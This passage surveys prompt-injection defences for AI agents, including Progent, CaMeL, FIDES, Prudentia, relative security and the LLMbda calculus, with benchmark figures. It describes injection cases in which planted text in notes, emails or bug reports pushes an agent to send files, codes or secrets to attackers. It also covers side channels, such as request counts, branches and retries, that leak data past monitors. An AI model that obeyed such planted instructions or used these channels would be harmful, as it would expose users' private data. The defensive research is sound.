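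*Execute-Only Agents* (Tiwari and Williams, 2026) proposes a design in which no model reads untrusted data. The model writes a script from the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it can debug the script on invented data. The script then runs on the real data in a sealed environment, and its output never returns to the model. To show unread mail, for example, a script only has to call the right tool and display the result.

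Tiwari and Williams sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand and judged that scripts could complete 76 of them (78%). For 20 of those, the tool descriptions gave enough information to write the script. The other 56 also required guessing the format of the data, for example to extract a date from an email. The remaining 21 tasks needed a model to read the content. The share of tasks that scripts could complete ranged from 57% in the Slack setting to 100% in the travel setting.

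These figures describe what a suitable script could do. Tiwari and Williams had not yet measured how often a model writes such a script or how well the design withstands attacks. A script written before anyone has seen the email may well fail when it has to find a date in free-form text. The request to the company's assistant to list the messages that need an answer today would probably belong with the 21, since it depends on what the messages mean.

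### Progent and rules for tool calls

Capability restriction avoids some of these losses by letting the agent read whatever it needs and checking what it tries to do. The tool filter in AgentDojo is coarse because it can only allow or remove a whole tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the arguments passed to a tool. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding calls to one tool under stated conditions, such as "allow a Slack message if the recipient is Alice". Ordinary code checks every call. Rules that forbid take precedence over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, when a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

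Writing a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them. It bases the initial policy on only the user's request and the list of tools, both of which Shi and colleagues treat as trusted. But some requests don't reveal which actions they will require. In their main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, so the initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy then has to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. A fixed plan would not have worked, because the agent could not know which actions were necessary until it read the email.

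An attacker can try to widen the policy in the same way. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and otherwise an expansion. Progent checks whether *P*′ would allow any call that *P* would block using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It applies narrowings automatically and submits expansions for approval, so the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policies. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

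In the latest version of the paper, Progent lowers the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, with little change in utility on either. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, served as both the agent and the policy writer. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent prefer a particular hotel, because booking any of the hotels would be a legitimate call and Progent is not meant to stop such attacks.

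The 1.0% attack success rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules, not monotonic confinement. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's check blocked nothing. GPT-4o sometimes wrote rules with hostile text in front of it, but their own adaptive attacks raised attack success only slightly. When they kept the initial policy fixed, so that no untrusted text could influence it, 2.5% of attacks succeeded because the initial rules already allowed them. Updates lowered the rate because most of them tightened the rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not have been interrupted often.

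The guarantee covers changes to the policy, but the policy itself can still be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent for depending on correct and complete rules, and warns that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen them. Refusing all expansions would prevent this, but the agent could then not complete tasks like the to-do list. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust reduced attack success on that benchmark to zero.

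Progent's coverage also depends on how developers install it. As a proxy between an agent and outside tool servers, it requires no change to the agent, but it misses calls to tools built into the agent. Installing it inside the agent's program takes a few lines of code and can cover those calls too. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a rule-based gate reduced the success rate of 117 attacks from 98.3% to 43.6%. Additional controls reduced it to about 8%, and much of that further reduction came from an operating-system sandbox that confined whatever the gate let through. The complete system wrongly refused 6 of 54 legitimate requests.

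Restrictions have less measurable benefit when the model already resists the attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two newer models resisted all 20 banking attacks without any defence, so a strict list of approved payees could not reduce attack success further. The list did reduce utility from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.

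A rule about tools and arguments also doesn't account for where a value came from. In the to-do example, the Slack rule fixes the recipient but accepts any message. A similar rule for mail to the company's supplier would allow the assistant to send an answer about an invoice, but also a login code copied from another email.

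## Dataflow isolation

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The dual-LLM pattern keeps text planted in the notes from adding a step to the assistant's plan. But if an attacker has changed Bob's address in the notes, the assistant follows its original plan and sends the requested document to the attacker.

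*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow integrity from data flow security. Control flow integrity means untrusted text cannot change which calls the agent can make, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means untrusted text cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch is taken. Splitting the agent provides only control flow integrity. Dataflow isolation aims to provide data flow security by tracking where data came from and blocking its use where data from that source is not allowed.

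### One request through CaMeL

Bob's document is the opening example in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), where Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified program for this request might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
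address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, carries out the program line by line. The quarantined model fills in the address and the document's name.

The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. A value computed from several others inherits all their sources, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against that tool's policy.

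Suppose the document is a budget that only the user and Bob are allowed to read, and a contractor can edit the notes. The policy for sending mail permits a call if the user typed the recipient's address, or if the recipient is already allowed to read everything in the message.

| | Notes are genuine | Attacker has edited the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Bob's address, taken from the notes | An outside address, taken from the notes |
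| Attachment | The budget, for the user and Bob only | The budget, for the user and Bob only |
| Policy check | Bob may read the budget | The outsider may not read the budget |
| Result | The interpreter sends the mail | The interpreter refuses, or asks the user |

The program is the same in both cases and the address comes from an untrusted file, so a rule against untrusted recipients would have blocked the legitimate message too. An attacker can still exploit this policy because the notes also supply the document's name. If the attacker substitutes the name of another file that Bob may read, Bob gets the wrong document and the call breaks no rule.

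Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted values may determine which branch of a program runs but cannot add a new one. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged about 52 lines, with five tool calls and four branches. CaMeL's restricted Python has no user-defined or recursive functions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) proposes checking a program's types before it runs instead of tagging its data while it runs. This lets the model use all of Scala 3.

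*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) points out that the split also benefits privacy. The company hosting the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's files, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own machine.

### CaMeL's costs and remaining failures

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Others who ran it on the same benchmark got lower figures. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports 59.8% overall, but only 25% in the travel setting. *DRIFT* (2025) reports 35.4% for CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o mini, compared with 48.3% for the same model undefended. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL's released code completed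 29 of the 97 tasks, and that none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

The model's skill at planning probably explains part of this spread. The privileged model has to write code that processes results it will never see, so it needs to know their format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that information to every tool description, as in the original CaMeL tests. They then gave each agent in a multi-agent system its own CaMeL and tested five models on professional tasks. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had set no policies, so refused calls can't explain the loss.

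CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *DRIFT* reports roughly seven times as many tokens in total with GPT-4o mini. These figures are not directly comparable because the models differ and a total gives more weight to long runs than a median does.

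Two attacks in CaMeL's evaluation counted as successes, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains both. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed, and the attacker controlled the document. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case because the user had delegated the decision to the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation contained strings that AgentDojo checks for in the answer.

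Reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus* also show how much CaMeL's security depends on its policies. With policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but utility collapsed. In two other attacks that succeeded without policies, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. The attacker could therefore control the agent's tool calls without altering the program.

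### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop. Its planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, makes one call at a time and can take earlier results into account. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read the data.

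When the system combines data *x* and *y*, the result gets the join of their labels, ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), the least restrictive label that respects both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the two sets of readers. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read *x*, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read *y*, only Ben and Carol may read text based on both. A model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in its input, because there is no precise way to tell which parts of the input influenced the output.

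These labels can stop the mail assistant from sending a supplier a login code along with an answer about an invoice. The supplier may read the invoice thread, but only the user may read the message with the code. Only the user may therefore read a reply that draws on both, so a policy that requires every recipient to be a permitted reader blocks it. The same policy allows a reply that draws only on the invoice thread.

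That confidentiality policy limits what an injection can leak, but not what else it can do. A second policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if both the decision to make the call and the call's arguments are trusted. Developers can relax this requirement for particular arguments. For example, they can require a trusted recipient but let the message body draw on a web search.

If the planner reads untrusted text, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, much as in Biba's low-water mark rule, and it can no longer make calls that require a trusted conversation. FIDES postpones this by hiding any part of a tool result whose label is more restrictive than the conversation's. The planner might see when an email arrived but only variable names in place of its subject and body. It can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model process it and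 store the answer in a new variable. It can also read the variable's contents, but the conversation then takes on the more restrictive label for the rest of the task.

Some tasks require the planner to act on something it learns from untrusted text. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of the last three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model can check the emails, and the system restricts its output to yes or no. FIDES records the answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can let the planner read a yes or no and still create the event. The planner then has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them on without reading them. An attacker can cause an unwanted event or falsify its details, but can't deliver an instruction to the planner through a yes or no. As with the restricted values of Jacob and colleagues, developers must decide how much attacker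 influence is acceptable.

### Comparing the two costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without the yes-or-no feature, which few of the tasks needed. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
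| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and hiding untrusted text raised it to 50%. Travel was an exception: the ordinary agent lost nothing because many travel tools were allowed to run after it had read untrusted text, while GPT-4o struggled with FIDES's variables. Switching to o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate there from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intended, since the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file.

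Of the injections, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies off, because its planner could still open hidden text and act on it. With the policies on, AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected the discrepancies by hand and reduced the count to zero. Across the systems, the cases they removed included calls that AgentDojo counted as successes although the policy had blocked them, actions that the policy permits, and attacks that only changed text. They therefore found that no attack violated the policy, though some attacks may still have had unwanted effects.

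The labels also had an advantage that a real deployment would lack, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the hidden description. This broke no rule because amounts counted as trusted, even though outsiders who send the user money choose the amount.

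CaMeL's main limitation is that its privileged model has to plan every step before the first tool call. It suits requests whose steps are clear from the start, even if they involve a lot of untrusted text. FIDES can adapt as it goes, but is restricted when the next step depends on untrusted text. Given a to-do list in an email, CaMeL's privileged model can't read the list and choose new steps, while FIDES's planner can read it but can then take few of the listed actions without approval.

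In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on a public software project. One report contains a planted instruction to open a file of secrets and post its contents. The agent is allowed to open the file, but the contents are labeled "private", and after reading them the agent can no longer use the tool for posting public comments. It loses the use of the file-editing tool as soon as it reads the bug report, because the report is untrusted.

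### What the labels miss

The CaMeL paper states that prompt injections are not yet solved and lists several limits. One is that outsiders can sometimes infer private data from what the program does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that requests a web page a secret number of times. The page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests, even though the requests don't contain it. An error that occurs only when a private value meets some condition can also reveal one bit, because the calls that should have followed never arrive. A program's running time can reveal information too.

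CaMeL's strict mode addresses part of this by treating everything inside a branch or loop as dependent on the value that controls it. More values then carry restrictive tags, so the interpreter refuses legitimate calls more often. Tallam and Miller suggest capping the number of repetitions, combining repeated requests into one, and returning errors as ordinary values so that the program continues whether or not an error occurs.

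FIDES has a similar gap. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into a tool call but not what an observer could infer from the sequence of calls. They considered noninterference, a stronger property, too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had used a tool that may read secrets.

Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that influence also spreads through paraphrase, decisions, and memories that an agent keeps between sessions. On their benchmark of 400 scenarios, their tool NeuroTaint was substantially better than FIDES at detecting whether data from a given source had reached a given action. However, NeuroTaint works offline, so it can audit what an agent did but can't block a tool call.

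Neither system prevents harm that consists only of misleading text, such as a falsified summary. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also require the text of a message to be trusted. Under that policy, the assistant could never send anyone a summary of a stranger's email.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL has a policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. FIDES also needs labels on its data sources. Microsoft's release treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, the opposite of the fail-safe defaults Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default.

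### How often a person has to step in

The system can ask the user to approve a call instead of refusing it. The CaMeL paper warns that frequent requests cause fatigue, and Willison adds that even careful people may start saying yes to everything. Such approvals provide little protection, so the number of requests affects security as well as convenience.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures this in two ways. Human-intervention load is the total number of times a person would have to step in across the tasks the agent completes. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions each. TCR@0 therefore counts only tasks completed without help, while TCR@∞ places no limit on help.

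Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier papers, including CaMeL's, compared a protected agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that may take any action. Many real agents instead ask the user before every consequential action. Compared with such an agent, one that uses labels can save the user work, because the user has to approve only the calls that the policy would refuse.

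Their own agent, Prudentia, adds two things to FIDES. Its planner knows the policies and labels, and has to justify opening untrusted text before it does so. It can also ask the user to endorse the text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. The results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo are averages over five runs:

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ | Human-intervention load |
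|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without help, fewer than FIDES's 50.3%. Failed tasks add nothing to the load, so an agent can have a low load because it fails often. FIDES had a load of only 7.8 with GPT-4o, but even with unlimited help it completed only 56.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the agent that always asks.

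On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no interventions and no attack diverted it. Attacks diverted the agent without labels in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. The tasks suited Prudentia because the user only wanted to comment on or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written.

Prudentia's planning costs more. In AgentDojo's Workspace setting with GPT-4o, the average task cost 3.9 cents with Prudentia and 1.7 cents with FIDES, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the expense.

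The evaluation counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every legitimate request. Its security results also assume that the user would notice and stop harmful ones. Endorsement makes this assumption more important. If the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email with ten tasks, the instruction becomes trusted along with the rest of the email, and the agent can act on it without asking again.

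## What has been proved about agents, and under which assumptions

Costa and colleagues proved a property for FIDES that does not cover what an agent reveals through its choice of calls. Noninterference covers such leaks but would forbid too much. Two research projects from 2026 aim for a guarantee that covers these leaks and still leaves an agent useful. One compares the agent with a version of itself that never obeys planted text. The other proves noninterference for a whole programming language and lets programs make explicit exceptions.

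### Noninterference and declassification

Let *s* be the user's private data, *a* everything the attacker sends, and Obs(*s*, *a*) everything the attacker sees in return. Noninterference requires that

Obs(*s*₁, *a*) = Obs(*s*₂, *a*) for all *s*₁, *s*₂ and *a*.

The formula compares two runs that get the same attacker input and differ only in the secret.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that answers anyone's emailed meeting requests with Alice's availability. If Alice is free on Tuesday in one run and busy in another, the replies differ, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it did what Alice wanted. To satisfy noninterference, it would have to send the same reply whatever her calendar contained.

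The problem predates agents. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* (2009) that even a password checker reveals something when it rejects a wrong guess. The usual remedy is declassification, in which a policy specifies the information the system may release. If δ(*s*) is that information, the system must satisfy the formula only for pairs of secrets with δ(*s*₁) = δ(*s*₂). For Alice's assistant, δ(*s*) could be her free times. Two calendars with the same free times must then produce the same reply, even if their appointments differ.

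Someone has to write δ for every task, because tasks differ in what they may release. The meeting assistant may release free times, an assistant that sends Bob the budget may release the budget, and one that only summarises mail for its user may not release anything. A policy can be right about what the system may release and still be too weak. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a policy allows the release of four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number.

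An agent can obey a planted instruction without being insecure. If an attacker's email tells Alice's assistant to reply with her availability, and it does, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

### A reference agent that never obeys

Relative security measures the leakage that the injection adds. *Relative security* (Dongol, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the concept for processors, which often execute instructions before determining whether the program needs them. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploit this to read secrets. A program is relatively secure if everything it leaks on such a processor would also leak on one that executed instructions strictly in order.

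Dongol applies the same comparison to agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted. A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model performs the steps that need it, such as summarising an email. A monitor allows or refuses each tool call and each read of untrusted content. The reference agent has the same plan, monitor, starting memory and trusted inputs, but its model never treats untrusted text as an instruction.

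A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker input, different secrets and different observations. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks the difference between two secrets, the reference agent can leak the difference between the same two. The two reference runs must share an attacker input, but that input can differ from the one sent to the real agent. An injected instruction to send the calendar is therefore acceptable, because a meeting request could make the reference agent reveal the same information. The agent is not relatively secure if an injection makes it add a private reset code to its reply, because no email makes the reference agent send that code.

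The plan takes the place of a release policy, so nobody has to write one. A company that wants to limit what the plan itself discloses can prove the limit for the reference agent, which involves no injection. Dongol proves that any relatively secure agent then obeys the same limit.

Relative security can accept an agent that leaks more in one message than the reference agent does. Suppose the plan is a password checker that reads a guess from the attacker and replies only whether it matches the secret, but an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two secrets, the attacker could have told them apart on the reference agent by guessing one of them. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this agent because the input to the reference agent must not depend on the secret.

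### The fence theorem

Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an email. Her agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch an attacker's page with the account number in the URL. The plan contains no fetch, so the reference agent shows the attacker nothing, and the leak is due entirely to the injection. Dongol calls this agent the Leaky Summariser.

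In the Fenced Summariser, the monitor revokes the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing. The fence theorem generalises this example. It states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call, and nothing grants any of them back.
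- Each injected instruction produces a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The attacker may choose any schedule, but it can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. The arguments of the injected call may depend on anything in the agent's memory.
- The attacker observes at the event level, which means seeing the contents and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing.
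- The run eventually ends. For an agent that loops forever, the model must also be unable to go on obeying forever.

The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no planted instruction to follow, so both agents take the same steps. After that read, the monitor blocks every injected call without changing its own state, while the reference agent waits. When the real agent returns to its plan, both agents take the same step and get the same response. The attacker therefore sees the same calls in both runs.

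Some of these conditions are restrictive. If an injection can run a small program, it can leak a secret by copying it into a variable that the plan later sends in a call the fence has to allow. Dongol proves a second theorem for this case, which assumes that the system discards whatever the injected program writes and that the fence covers reads as well as calls.

Event-level observation also misses leaks through the number of calls that reach the attacker, because it compares only runs in which that number is the same between one read and the next. Suppose a monitor lets the agent fetch only a newsletter, and an injection makes it fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor blocks the forbidden page, so a recipient could learn the secret from whether the extra request arrived. The event-level definition misses this leak because it never compares the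 two runs.

### Where the fence goes and what a user approves

Dongol tests the definitions on small example agents, called litmus tests. Three of them have a tool for sending messages and a plan in which the agent gives up that tool by calling a lock.

| Agent | When the plan locks the sending tool | What an injected message can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | After reading the email and then a secret | The secret |
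| Middle Fence | After reading the email but before the secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Before reading the email | Nothing, because the tool is gone |

Middle Fence looks safe only if no secret matters except the one in the plan. An agent may also have kept private data from an earlier session, and an injected message can carry that data out before the lock.

A fence prevents an agent from answering an email after reading it. Asking the user for approval avoids this, but the result depends on what the user approves. In Tool Approval, Alice reads and approves a draft reply, and the monitor then permits the next message, whatever it contains. If the model obeys a planted instruction after the approval but before sending the reply, it sends the private data instead. The injected message also uses up the approval, so Alice's own reply is never sent.

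In Call Approval, the monitor permits only the exact reply that Alice approved. An injected message gets through only if it is identical to that reply, so an event-level attacker learns nothing extra. An attacker who can time each step learns slightly more, because if the private data equals the approved reply, the injected copy goes out one step early and reveals the match.

An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools restored for each email. Restoring them while the previous email is still in the model's context causes a leak, because the model can later follow instructions in that email. Restoring them only in a new session with an empty context is secure under the conditions of the fence theorem for endless loops.

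Other litmus tests concern defences from earlier designs. In one plan, the agent asks a quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. CaMeL-style tags let the message through because both numbers are public, but a corrupted answer can reveal a private note through the choice of number. The plan satisfies explicit secrecy, the property that Costa and colleagues proved for FIDES, but violates relative security. Marking untrusted text so that the model will ignore it also fails, whatever marking is used, because the definition of relative security lets the attacker choose how the model responds to marked text.

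Restrictions that are safe separately don't always combine safely under this definition. The Leaky Summariser is secure with only its inbox or only its fetch tool, but leaks when it has both. Removing a tool can even change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan itself sends the attacker a secret, and an injection sends the same secret by fetching a page. The injection discloses nothing new, so the agent is relatively secure. If the monitor revokes the sending tool, the planned disclosure stops but the injected one continues, so the agent fails even though it has fewer ways to disclose the secret than before. The verdict changes because the reference agent improves more than the real one.

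For the same reason, a useless agent can satisfy the definition. A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, since the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't do anything either. A company still needs ordinary tests of whether the agent completes its tasks.

### What the proof covers

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker can see or on a further assumption. Most of the security proofs cover only the attack in the example. For instance, the calendar assistant is secure against the instruction "send your calendar", but a different instruction could cause a leak if the agent also held a reset code.

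The proofs take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. They build on *Relative Security*, an existing Isabelle library. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof. Isabelle can't check whether the formal definitions match the paper's intended meaning, so people compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle counterpart.

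The theorems apply to a real system only if its runtime satisfies seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | The interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change steps | A model that redirects a planned message |
| Complete mediation | Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | A browser that bypasses the monitor |
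| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the model's context only after the monitor allows the read | A runtime that loads an email before checking |
| Silent denials | The attacker cannot see any effect of a refused call | A visible error message or public log |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | A reply that loads an image from the attacker's site |
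| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text | A long-term memory that carries over |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the system trusts | A trusted calendar that accepts strangers' invitations |

These assumptions make the mediation and tampering premises of a design argument more specific. AgentDojo's test program satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads because it carries out every call and can check each one first, but a deployed agent may not satisfy them.

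Relative security covers only leaks, not hijacking in which the agent discloses nothing, such as when it pays the wrong person. Dongol also leaves out side channels, multi-agent systems, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The theorem also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. It doesn't cover the company's mail assistant, both because the assistant consists of two cooperating agents and because a model decides what to do after each result.

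### Noninterference for a whole language

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a different approach that doesn't require a fixed plan. The paper is the July revision of *The LLMbda Calculus*, first published in February. LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. A program can send a prompt to a model, run code that the model writes, and copy or clear a conversation. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. The dual-LLM pattern is one of many programs that can be written in LLMbda. It sends untrusted text to a separate conversation and then discards that conversation.

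Garby and colleagues' main theorem is that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that generate and run new code. Because a language model's output is random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs. A program may also fail to finish, for example because a policy check stops it, and the theorem allows the probability of this to depend on secret data.

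Let μ₁ and μ₂ give the probability of each visible output under two different secrets. Each may total less than 1, since some runs produce no output. The theorem requires that some third assignment, also totaling at most 1, be at least as large as both μ₁ and μ₂ for every output. In other words, the two cases could become identical if some of the unfinished runs finished. The distance between μ₁ and μ₂, defined as half the sum of their absolute differences over all outputs, is then at most (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities of not finishing. If these probabilities are 10% and 20%, the distance is at most 15%. If the program always finishes, μ₁ and μ₂ must be equal.

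The proof constructs the third assignment from a modified version of the program. Whenever a label shows that a computation depends on something the observer isn't allowed to see, the modified version skips the computation and returns an empty value. This version gives the same result for both secrets because it skips everything that could differ, and it produces every visible output at least as often as the original.

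Working out these rules exposed two gaps in CaMeL. First, its interpreter labels a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes the variable, but not when the program skips that branch. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal a secret while keeping its public label. LLMbda closes this gap by stopping a program that tries to change public state inside a branch that depends on a secret. Second, CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

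Garby and colleagues wrote both the interpreter and the proofs in Lean, another proof checker, so the theorems apply to the program that actually calls the model. This removes much of the usual gap between a mathematical description and the running code. The proofs still treat the network call to the model as a fixed function and assume that all data sources are part of the program, whereas a real agent uses outside tools. *PerMIT* (2026) also uses Lean, to protect agents' long-term memory. Its checked theorems hold for any agent strategy and cover an interpreter for a single user, but its protocol for sharing trust between users has no machine-checked proof.

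### CaMeL with and without its checks

Strict noninterference would make many banking tasks impossible, because a payment often depends on an untrusted file. LLMbda therefore has a command, endorse, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Endorsing a value can still cause a harmful action, but a second theorem shows that it cannot cause a secret to leak, even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

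Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in the language. Randori first writes and corrects its plan on invented data, then runs the final version on the real account. This avoids retries that depend on untrusted results. They tested Randori and reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking setting, with 16 user tasks, 9 attacks on each, and 3 repetitions. Some CaMeL runs didn't finish, so its attack figures cover only completed runs.

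| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 0 of 432 |
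| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 0 of 432 |

The published security scores count attacks that the agent resisted. With its checks off, CaMeL scored 138 out of 141 on MiMo-v2.5, so three attacks succeeded.

Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halved its utility. It stopped only five more attacks, because few attacks succeeded without the checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a call that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. Fixing the plan in advance was usually enough to stop those attacks. The checks mattered mainly in the other 47 combinations, where the plan could include the calls the attacker needed.

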